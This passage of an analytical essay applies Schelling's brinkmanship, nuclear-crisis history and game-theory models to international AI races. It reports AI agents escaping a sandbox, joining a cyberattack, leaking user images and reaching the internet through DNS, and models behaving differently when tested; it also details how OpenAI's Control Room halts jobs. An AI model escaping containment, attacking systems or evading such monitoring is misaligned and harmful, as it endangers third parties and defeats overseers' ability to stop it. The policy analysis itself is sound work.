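Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming that each state chooses once, knows how much harm a catastrophe would do and acts as a single decision-maker, and that the competition ends when one state succeeds. They argue that expert warnings, public opinion and new government institutions show that leaders see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They think competition still dominates for now.

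### How people behave in an experimental race

These models assume rational players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how real people make similar choices. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company competing with the other to develop a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people.

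In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more at once, in the game's own currency:

| A player's choice | Payoff if the opponent chose Safe | Payoff if the opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. Its probability was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

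Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum. They found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The payoffs suggest one explanation, which is that a small risk was well worth taking even when the maximum risk was severe. In a nine-round game with a 90% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once took a 10% risk of a setback. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, that choice also broke the tie, so the player won 100 units instead of 50.

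The competitor's behaviour mattered more. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead in one statistical model, a barely significant effect (p = 0.048). In a second model, which left out players' first-round choices, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against treating them as causal.

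If the patterns hold, they are discouraging for anyone who hopes to win a concession by racing, since players more often matched a risk-taking opponent than backed off. But the experiment differed from brinkmanship. Each player's Unsafe choices endangered only that player's own earnings, and an opponent's recklessness could even help a player, because a setback could strike the winner. Players could not make demands, and they never had to decide whether to give way to end a danger to both.

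## Whether rivals can see the danger

Schelling pointed out that a risk intimidates only those who appreciate it. If one climber threatens another by walking up to a cliff edge, the threat fails if the second thinks the ground there is firm. To feel pressure from an AI threat, a rival would need to know how capable the threatener's AI is, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and whether the threatener has raised the danger on purpose. A satellite photograph of a data centre gives some evidence of capability, but it can't show whether the engineers inside have stopped testing what they build, or why.

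### What intelligence services can detect

The Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan in 1949. The explosion threw radioactive material into the air, and American and British weather aircraft collected samples on paper filters over the following days and weeks. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that even then, some senior officials in Washington doubted that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb until they saw further intelligence.

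According to the same article, there will probably be no equivalent of the paper filter for superintelligence. Neither side is likely to have good enough intelligence to tell when the other has crossed the threshold, or when an AI system has begun to improve itself in a continuing loop. Even the developer might only gradually recognise what it had built, especially if the system did not resemble human intelligence.

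The contrast is smaller than it seems, since the filters detected a test only after it had taken place, and the Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised American leaders again in 1957. But by the time of the Cuban crisis, each government already knew that the other had working nuclear weapons. A state that threatened its rival with a new, untried AI system would be asking the rival to fear capabilities it couldn't confirm.

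AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by sabotage, relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres. These are hard to hide and roughly indicate how much AI a country could train or run, but they reveal much less about what its researchers have learned to do with the hardware. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter as much, and satellites can't detect them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

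A government that judges a rival's AI progress by its hardware can overestimate or underestimate it. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a rush towards superintelligence, when the chips were for a national cloud computing service. Or it might overlook a new model design and learn of the breakthrough too late. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence reports to keep up, and at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. According to AI Frontiers, China can monitor its rivals more easily than they can monitor China, because Western laboratories guard their secrets poorly and Chinese ones are difficult to infiltrate. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish models that anyone can download and run, so foreign researchers can examine them directly.

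Developers also publish test results for their own models. These help, but Rendall and colleagues write that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and they judge existing assessments of its capabilities imprecise and often inaccurate. Frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. A published score therefore gives a rival a rough idea of what a model can do and a less reliable idea of what it will do in use, and it doesn't show what the developer has chosen not to publish.

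Much of this difficulty comes from assuming that the observed state wants to hide, as a state that feared sabotage would. A state practising brinkmanship wants its rival to see the danger, so it could demonstrate its best system or let foreign experts try it. The rival would still have to decide whether the demonstration was honest. An honest demonstration would reduce the secrecy between them, which does not always make a race safer.

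### What happens when rivals know each other's capabilities

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state starts with a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety comes at the expense of speed, so the state's performance in the race is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

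e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a lead in performance counts compared with luck. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6.

The winner then uses the technology. With probability s it works safely, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that harms both states. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. Here η (eta) measures enmity. When η is 1, a state regards its rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

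Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. Information about rivals' capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. If states learn that one is far ahead, the leader can be careful and still expect to win, and the other gains little by cutting safety. If they learn that they are nearly level, both will cut safety to get ahead.

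The difference is easiest to see in the extreme case, where the better performer always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity η, capped at 1. If each state knows only its own capability, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), also capped at 1. For a leader with a capability of 0.95 and an enmity of 0.9, these formulas give the following risks of disaster.

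| Rival's capability | Risk if capabilities are public | Risk if each state knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 50% |

Under secrecy, this leader takes a moderate risk because it has to allow for rivals of every strength. Averaged over all possible pairs of rivals, public knowledge makes the race safer unless decisiveness is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, which also has an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge makes the race safer when m is below 6. At those values, luck matters enough that close rivals gain little by cutting safety, and rivals who know each other's strength respond to this sooner than those who have to guess.

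The race is more dangerous if the loser's work can also cause the disaster, no matter what the states know. This could happen if an AI developer lost control of a system before the race was over. When enmity is 0.9 and the winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose up to 45% less safety than they would if only the winner's work mattered.

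Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases, one of which looks like a failed attempt at leverage. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would accept that it was far behind and give in to Soviet demands. The US Air Force believed this, but the United States responded by building missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

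Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have taken this risky course if Moscow had backed up its claims. But proof can also push a rival to move faster. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had treated as a low priority, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations.

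Mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress drove the first nuclear race too. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to pursue the bomb, later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

The model leaves out the demands that states make of each other and their uncertainty about the risk, both of which are important in brinkmanship. Both states in the model know exactly how likely disaster is at a given level of safety, whereas real competitors have no formula for calculating this for AI.

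### Disagreement about how dangerous AI is

Two governments could agree about what an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Informed opinion varies widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Hubinger still considers current models low-risk. Rendall and colleagues read James Fearon as discounting the threat from superintelligence because nobody can yet conceive of it. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

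Surveys show a similar division. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such AI would not necessarily cause a disaster, since people might still keep it under control, and the survey predates the models now in use. Policymakers may be harder to frighten than researchers. Rendall and colleagues expect them to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence and experience of it.

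An invented example shows what such disagreement does to a threat. Country A threatens to race for another year unless country B makes a concession. A thinks the extra year adds 10% to the risk of catastrophe, while B thinks it adds 0.5%. B's resolve, the largest risk it would accept in order to prevail, is 5%. (It would be 5% if, for instance, B gained 10 by prevailing, lost 10 by submitting and lost 390 in a catastrophe.)

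By B's own estimate, holding out is worth 9.95 − 1.95 = 8, assuming that A gives up if B lasts the year. Submitting is worth −10, so B holds out. If B accepted A's estimate, holding out would be worth 9 − 39 = −30, and B would give way. If B thought one of the two estimates must be correct, it would give way once it considered A's more than about 47% likely. But A benefits if B believes the higher estimate, so B has reason to distrust whatever A tells it about the danger.

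The threat may also backfire on A. If A's resolve is 5% too, then A believes a year of racing carries more risk than it is willing to accept. This gives A a strong reason to stop that B doesn't have. B could win a concession just by continuing to race, without making any threat. In such a dispute, the side that takes the danger more seriously has the weaker bargaining position, even if it is right about the danger.

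People in nuclear crises also disagreed about the odds of war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy thought nuclear war was far more likely than Ellsberg's working group did. But everyone knew what nuclear weapons did to cities, because the effects at Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been immediate and visible. With AI, people disagree even about whether the disaster is possible.

The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel, because its scientists worried about a danger in the technology itself. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Teller and others stayed worried until after the first test. A sceptical government could have asked its own physicists to repeat the calculations.

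AI developers have nothing comparable to hand over. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards an AI system for doing what its trainers want, but why it does so remains largely unknown, and very different goals could produce the same behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A government that threatened others with such a system might not know how large the danger was.

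Experience could narrow the disagreement. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems have already knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them. A serious accident would presumably persuade more people. But even with good evidence that today's systems misbehave, people could still disagree about far more capable ones.

### The secret nuclear alert of 1969

A rival that understands a danger may still not realise that someone has raised it deliberately. This happened with nuclear weapons too, when the United States secretly raised the readiness of its nuclear forces around the world from October 13 to 30, 1969. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes bombers on higher alert, more missile submarines at sea and naval manoeuvres from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. In the last few days, nuclear-armed bombers flew circuits over eastern Alaska.

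Burr and Kimball conclude that President Nixon wanted to worry the Soviet Union into pressing its ally North Vietnam to compromise in the Paris peace talks. On October 17 the White House chief of staff wrote in his diary that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese.

The alert had to attract the attention of Soviet intelligence without being noticed by the American public or allied governments, and it had to worry Moscow without provoking it. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, restated the official requirement in a memorandum proposing further measures, *Additional Actions for US Military Readiness Tests* (Wheeler, 1969), which said they should be "discernible to the Soviets but not threatening". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of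 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, Wheeler told the defence secretary afterwards that he could hardly measure the operation's success because he did not know its objectives.

American intelligence looked for a Soviet reaction but found little, and saw no sign of acute concern. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969) lists several unusual military moves by Communist states but clearly connects only one with the alert. Among the others, two Soviet missile ships had turned round in the Red Sea. The CIA attributed this to a local situation, since three American ships had sailed to waters off Somalia, where an assassination and a coup had just taken place. Military exercises and a crisis in Lebanon made other Soviet moves hard to interpret.

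By 2015 historians had found nothing from the Soviet side to show that Moscow knew of Nixon's secret nuclear alert. Burr and Kimball (2015) add that the alert changed neither Soviet policy on Vietnam nor North Vietnam's position in the talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* reports that the Soviet ambassador in Washington showed no knowledge of the alert or concern about it. The National Security Archive raises the possibility that Soviet leaders noticed the alert but took it for a bluff. Much of the American intelligence on Soviet reactions remains secret, so nobody can yet say whether Soviet leaders missed the alert or thought it was a bluff.

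Its purpose is also in dispute. State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. Besides the Vietnam theory, they considered whether Nixon meant to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. Since the historians could not settle what the alert meant, Soviet analysts could hardly have been sure at the time.

In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) judged Nixon's nuclear alert both ineffective and dangerous. One danger was that it overlapped with a scheduled exercise in which commanders rehearsed nuclear war. An American intelligence official warned that Soviet listeners might pick up messages from the exercise and connect them with the real movements of American forces. The Pentagon then cut the exercise back. Nixon also did not fully control what Moscow could see. Sagan and Suri describe officials and commanders who resisted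 his orders, ignored parts of them or carried them out in ways that suited their own organisations.

Nixon's alert therefore raised the risk of an accident without gaining him any visible leverage. A government that secretly cut its AI testing could do the same, and it would have a similar motive for secrecy, since its own citizens might object. Kennedy avoided the problem in 1962 by announcing both the blockade and his demand on television. A government could make its intention clear by announcing an AI threat just as openly, but its rival would still have to judge how dangerous the AI was.

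### What verification could show

Verification could help with part of that judgment. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, measure its electricity use and estimate how much computing it did. But those figures would not show how dangerous the work was. If two laboratories did the same amount of computing, and one devoted a fifth of it to safety tests while the other ran none, inspectors would get the same readings from both.

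The amount of computing needed to build a dangerous system will also change. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Suppose, to take an invented rate, that the computing needed for a given ability halved every year. After three years, a training run could produce the same ability as a run eight times its size could at the start, and an inspector who checked only the size of runs would miss the improvement. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the related objection that deterrence by sabotage relies on red lines for AI development that are unclear and that nobody can monitor.

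Monitoring hardware is more informative when the hardware is idle. A data centre without power isn't training a model, and two governments can agree on that even if they disagree about how dangerous the model would have been. So monitoring may be more useful for confirming a mutual pause, or for showing that a threatener has stopped after its rival gave way, than for making the original threat frightening. It would work only if neither side had hidden data centres and both tolerated inspections. Rendall and colleagues consider it a key question whether states would accept the monitoring that an agreement to restrict AI would need.

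To let a rival judge the danger for itself, a threatener would have to reveal much more, including its test records, its safeguards and probably the model. AI tools may one day let inspectors check these without learning much else, but AI Frontiers warns that such tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late. It also sees little difference between spying on a rival's progress and stealing the secrets needed to beat that rival. Inspectors who learned enough about a system to fear it might also learn how to build one, so the threatener could have to give up part of its lead to be believed.

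## Whether a dangerous step can be taken back

Even a rival that believes the danger is real gains nothing by giving way if the danger would be just as great afterwards. Giving way reduces the danger only if someone can undo the dangerous step.

This condition can fail in Schelling's chess game. If other pieces block the retreat of Black's queen, Black can't withdraw it, however frightening the die may be. White's threat with the knight is then pointless, except as a way to force a negotiation, perhaps about clearing a path for the queen.

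In AI competition, the threatener is more likely than its rival to take a step it can't undo. The rival could lift an export ban in a day, but the threatener may have no way to remove the danger it has created.

Powell's formula for resolve assumes that giving way ends the danger completely. A small change, which is not Powell's, drops that assumption. Let q be the share of the risk r that remains after the threatened state gives way. Submitting is now worth −s(1 − qr) − dqr, and the largest risk that the state would accept in order to prevail becomes

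R = (w + s)/(w + d − q(d − s)).

The invented payoffs used earlier (10 for prevailing, −10 for submitting and −190 for disaster) give these results:

| Share of the danger that remains after giving way | Largest risk the rival would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| Nine-tenths | 53% |
| All | 100% |

If the whole danger would remain even after the rival conceded, the rival should hold out at any level of risk, since it would run the same risk either way. But a threat can work without being fully reversible. When half the danger is permanent, getting the same concession takes less than twice the risk that a fully reversible threat would require.

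### Permanent commitments and permanent dangers

Strategists sometimes recommend doing something that can't be undone. In the game of chicken, a driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver will see it. The first driver can no longer swerve, so the second has to swerve to avoid a crash. This irrevocable commitment strengthens the threat because the second driver can still end the danger by swerving.

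A stuck queen can help Black in the same way. If it is across the line and unable to return, only White can prevent the die rolls, so White has to keep the knight on its own side. But if both pieces are across and stuck, neither player can stop the rolls, so neither can use the danger to get anything from the other.

In his 1962 television address, Kennedy publicly demanded that the missiles leave Cuba, so dropping the demand would have damaged him politically. But the danger was not permanent, because he could still easily lift the blockade.

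This combination is harder to arrange with AI. A driver who swerves makes both drivers safe, but a rival that lifts an export ban doesn't make the threatener's AI any safer. The threatener must still stop a training run or restore its tests, and if it has made itself unable to stop racing, it has nothing to offer in return. It would need a commitment that ended automatically, such as a law that suspended safety tests and reinstated them on the day the rival lifted the ban. The problem is smaller if the rival concedes by slowing its own AI development, because that directly removes the rival's part of the danger.

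### How far each AI step can be undone

The table below lists the main AI steps roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The times are estimates, except the fastest time for a training run, which comes from OpenAI.

| Dangerous step | Who could reverse it | How quickly | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a risky training run | The developer, by pausing it | Seconds to hours | The partly trained model, and the effects of anything it did outside the laboratory |
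| Deploying a model | The developer or the company that hosts it | Minutes to days | Work the model has done, and abilities that others have copied |
| Dropping safeguards | The developer, or a government | Minutes for a filter, months for skipped tests | Models trained or released in the meantime |
| Keeping a dangerous trained model | Whoever holds the copies, by deleting them | Minutes for known copies | Hidden or stolen copies, and the knowledge needed to train it again |
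| Publishing a method | Nobody | Never | The method, until a better one replaces it |
| Releasing open weights | Nobody | Never | Every downloaded copy and every modified version |

The best evidence about stopping a training run comes from OpenAI, which halted its own work twice in 2026. In July, thousands of its agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

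OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first halted every research job in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then checked each job separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 18 its largest planned run was still on hold.

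The second halt came after an agent working on a search task found on September 20 that it could reach a public chatbot through the sandbox's DNS, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

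The resulting pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI resumed the work with tighter security and no internet access, Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system now connects every research job that runs a model, and it halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains the steps:

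1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job.
2. When the job next asks to run the model, the software that runs it checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as ended, the software refuses the request.

The software briefly stores earlier permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests.

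The 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring system triggers the stop. Noticing a problem and judging how serious it is can take much longer. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged a concern. If the alert was about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

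This is fast enough for brinkmanship. Kennedy's blockade lasted more than three weeks after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, while a developer with such a system could stop a training run the day its rival gave way. But stopping the run wouldn't undo what the model had already done. Kahn reports, for example, that in some of the earlier incidents OpenAI's agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users to the internet.

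A paused training run is also easy to restart. OpenAI was training again after 11 days, and a threatener could do the same once it had its concession. This matters more when the rival's concession is hard to reverse. A government that had lifted an export ban could impose it again, which gives the threatener a reason to keep its word, but the government would have much less to withdraw if it had handed over chips or technical secrets.

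OpenAI did not make these pauses in response to a threat. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer can stop its most advanced work, but weaker evidence that it would stop to honour a bargain.

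### Deployed models, dropped safeguards and deletion

The September pause covered only OpenAI's internal research. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models kept running, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate means of taking its public models offline, so it could probably withdraw one quickly. The main obstacle would be the harm to customers, which grows as more businesses and public services rely on the model. A rival may therefore doubt that the threatener would go through with the withdrawal.

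Safeguards differ in how easily a developer can restore them. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may only need to be switched back on. Monitoring also needs computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors. Better isolation takes engineering work. In mid-August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI still had a significant number of jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure environments. If a laboratory has skipped four months of testing, a rival that makes concessions to reduce the risk may have to wait about four months for the reduction.

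Restoring a safeguard also doesn't by itself fix a model trained without it. 北京商报 reports that after the September incident, OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which it happened and planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task. A threatener that had trained several models under weak safeguards might have to abandon them all, even though their value would give it a reason to keep them.

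A developer that holds every copy of a trained model's weights can delete them in minutes, since they are only files. But it can't prove to inspectors or anyone else that every copy is gone, because one could be on a disk in another building or in the hands of a thief. The developer's staff would also remember how they built the model and could rebuild it with enough computing power.

### Open weights and copied abilities

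When a developer releases a model as open weights, anyone can download, copy and run its parameters. The developer can take down its own download page, but it can't control the copies other people have made. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail after release. In the evaluation it describes, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology.

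According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has called the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This permanence is also one attraction of open weights, since users can build on a model that no provider can change or shut down. In bargaining, it means that q, the share of the danger that remains after a concession, is close to 1.

Others can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, even if its developer never publishes the model itself. They send the model many questions, collect the answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. This requires only ordinary access to the stronger model. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI looks for users who do this after it releases a model, and that it can combine evidence from several accounts. But if OpenAI withdrew the model, the copiers would keep the answers they had already collected.

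Three estimates from 2026 indicate how quickly abilities at the frontier become available in open models:

- Epoch AI, a research group, found that between January and May the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its general index of capability.
- In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
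- On October 16, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months.

The higher October figure doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has grown, since the two organisations tested hacking ability in different ways.

These gaps limit how long the relief from a concession can last. Suppose a developer withdraws a dangerous new model soon after releasing it, because its rival has given way. If open models continue to lag by about six months, anyone will be able to download something similar after that time. The rival's relief would then be temporary unless the publishers of open weights stopped too. It could last longer if the model had never been released, because outsiders would have had none of its answers to copy.

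Publishing a method is just as permanent but less immediately dangerous, because someone who reads how to train a more capable model still needs chips, data and skilled staff to do it. Governments can therefore limit who uses a published method by controlling large data centres, at least until better algorithms let people use it on ordinary hardware.

### Nuclear steps were not all reversible either

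Steps taken in nuclear crises could not be fully reversed, so it would be unfair to hold AI to that standard. The missile that brought down the U-2 over Cuba killed its pilot, and both governments had staked their reputations on the outcome. After the crisis, both kept their nuclear arsenals, which continued to grow. Khrushchev's concession ended only the additional danger of war that the confrontation had created, but it was still worthwhile.

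An AI threat could meet the same standard. The general danger from AI would continue after a rival gave way, but the threatener might still be able to remove the danger it had recently added. Frontier training takes place in large data centres, which their owners can switch off. Even after an open release, the two sides could still bargain over whether to build or release the next, more capable model.

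The danger from a released model may also shrink as people adapt to it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks were possible because the fixes were public before users received them. A browser maker could reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner, even though nobody can recall the model from those who have it.

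A dangerous step is still harder to take back in AI, because copying a model costs almost nothing. A nuclear weapon stays where its owner puts it, and the owner can dismantle it. Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons has spread and can't be withdrawn, and the same is true of AI methods once they spread, but a new nuclear state also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Someone who downloads a finished model needs only the computers to run it.

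### Which steps could serve as a threat

A step suited to brinkmanship should produce danger only until the threatener calls it off. A risky training run could do this. Suppose a government orders a laboratory to reconnect its training systems to the internet and weaken their monitoring until a rival makes a concession, and that this adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each day. Over 30 days the total would be about 3%. If the rival gave way after 10 days, both sides would have run a risk of only about 1%. If the government had instead released a model that created the same daily danger, the danger would have continued after the rival's concession.

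Running powerful agents internally with fewer restrictions could work in the same way, as could a limited deployment that few people depended on. Switching off a filter could also serve as a threat if users can't do lasting harm before it is switched back on. Skipping tests is a weaker threat because the risk would take so long to fall after testing resumed. Keeping a dangerous model and offering to delete it is weaker still, because the rival couldn't confirm the deletion.

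A permanent step works as a threat only until the threatener takes it. A government could threaten to publish a model's weights unless its rival gave way by a certain date, and the rival could prevent the release by complying in time. But the government would have to choose the permanent harm deliberately, which brings back the credibility problem that Schelling's method was meant to solve. If it was ahead in the race, it would also be giving its rival the model. The threat makes more sense for a state that is behind, because it has less of an advantage to lose. Such a state could release one model to show that it was serious and then threaten to release a better one, though a concession could prevent only the second release.

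A loosely contained training run therefore comes closest to Schelling's die, since each day of training adds a risk, and stopping the run avoids the next day's risk. But the disaster may be that a system escapes and its developer can no longer shut it down. The developer then could not end the danger even if its rival conceded everything.

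## Who can stop the escalation

Brinkmanship works when a leader has partial control over the danger. A leader who could prevent every accident would not frighten a rival, because the rival would expect the leader to prevent them. But the leader must still be able to end the danger, to have something to offer in return for a concession.

The leader's threat can work even if it is uncertain whether the leader can end the danger. A rival that doubts this ability has less reason to give way, just as it would if the danger were only partly reversible, so the threat has to carry more risk to succeed. The threat becomes useless only as the chance that the leader can end the danger approaches zero.

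### Control in the Cuban missile crisis

On October 27, 1962, neither the US nor the Soviet government controlled everything its forces did. Bell and Macdonald recount that the Soviet commander who shot down a U-2 over Cuba had no authorisation from Moscow. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace the same day, and the United States sent F-102 fighters to protect it from Soviet aircraft. The F-102s carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures, and it was up to the pilot whether to fire one.

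During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 was carrying a nuclear torpedo near Cuba when American ships dropped depth charges to make it surface. Its commander took the explosions for an attack and ordered his officers to ready the torpedo, reportedly shouting that they would die but would sink the American ships. B-59 surfaced without firing. American leaders did not know that it had a nuclear weapon, so the torpedo made war more likely without putting extra pressure on Kennedy.

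Yet both leaders could still stop their own forces. Khrushchev at first told ships bound for Cuba to run the blockade, but those carrying weapons turned back when Moscow ordered them to. Kennedy chose not to retaliate for the lost U-2. On October 28 Khrushchev ordered his troops to stop work on the missile sites and ship the equipment home, and they obeyed.

Slow communication made it harder to settle the Cuban missile crisis. Official messages took six hours to deliver. Khrushchev's letter of October 26 took twelve hours to receive and decode, and his second letter arrived before Washington had drafted a reply. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy, attributed the peaceful outcome to "dumb luck". AI competitors can't reasonably be expected to have better control than Kennedy and Khrushchev had, but they would at least need to be able to end the danger by giving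 an order.

### Which crises allow brinkmanship

Bell and Macdonald argue that the course of a nuclear crisis depends on whether either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first, and on whether leaders can control escalation. Leaders have more control when they have firm command of their weapons and can talk to each other, when each side knows which actions would provoke a nuclear response, and when nuclear forces stay away from the fighting. Combining the two factors, incentive to strike first and control over escalation, gives four types of crisis.

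| Type | Reason to use nuclear weapons first | Leaders' control | Risk of nuclear use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | Lowest | Doklam border standoff between India and China, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | Moderate, from deliberate use | Kargil War between India and Pakistan, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Moderate, from uncontrolled escalation | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
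| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Highest, from both | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

In 1962 the United States could have launched between 1,000 and 2,000 nuclear warheads at the Soviet Union. But it did not know where all the Soviet warheads were, and it expected some to survive a first strike. Kennedy saw little use in having more weapons, since the Soviet Union had "enough to blow us up now anyway". Because he had nothing to gain by striking first, he could wait to see whether Khrushchev would give way.

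In the Kargil War, by contrast, India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, even though it suffered more casualties as a result. It feared that crossing the line might lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons deliberately. The situation resembled the simpler version of Schelling's chess game, in which a known move brings disaster and competent players avoid it.

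One can apply these types to AI by replacing the first use of nuclear weapons with the first deployment of a much more powerful AI. If being first brought a decisive advantage, each side would have a strong reason to hurry. If developers also had poor control over their systems, the race would most resemble a firestorm crisis. Bell and Macdonald expect signalling to be hard in such a crisis, because each side fears that the other will move first and is tempted to act before it does. They also expect the balance of forces to matter more than resolve. In AI, that would favour the state with the better technology over the one willing to run the greater risk.

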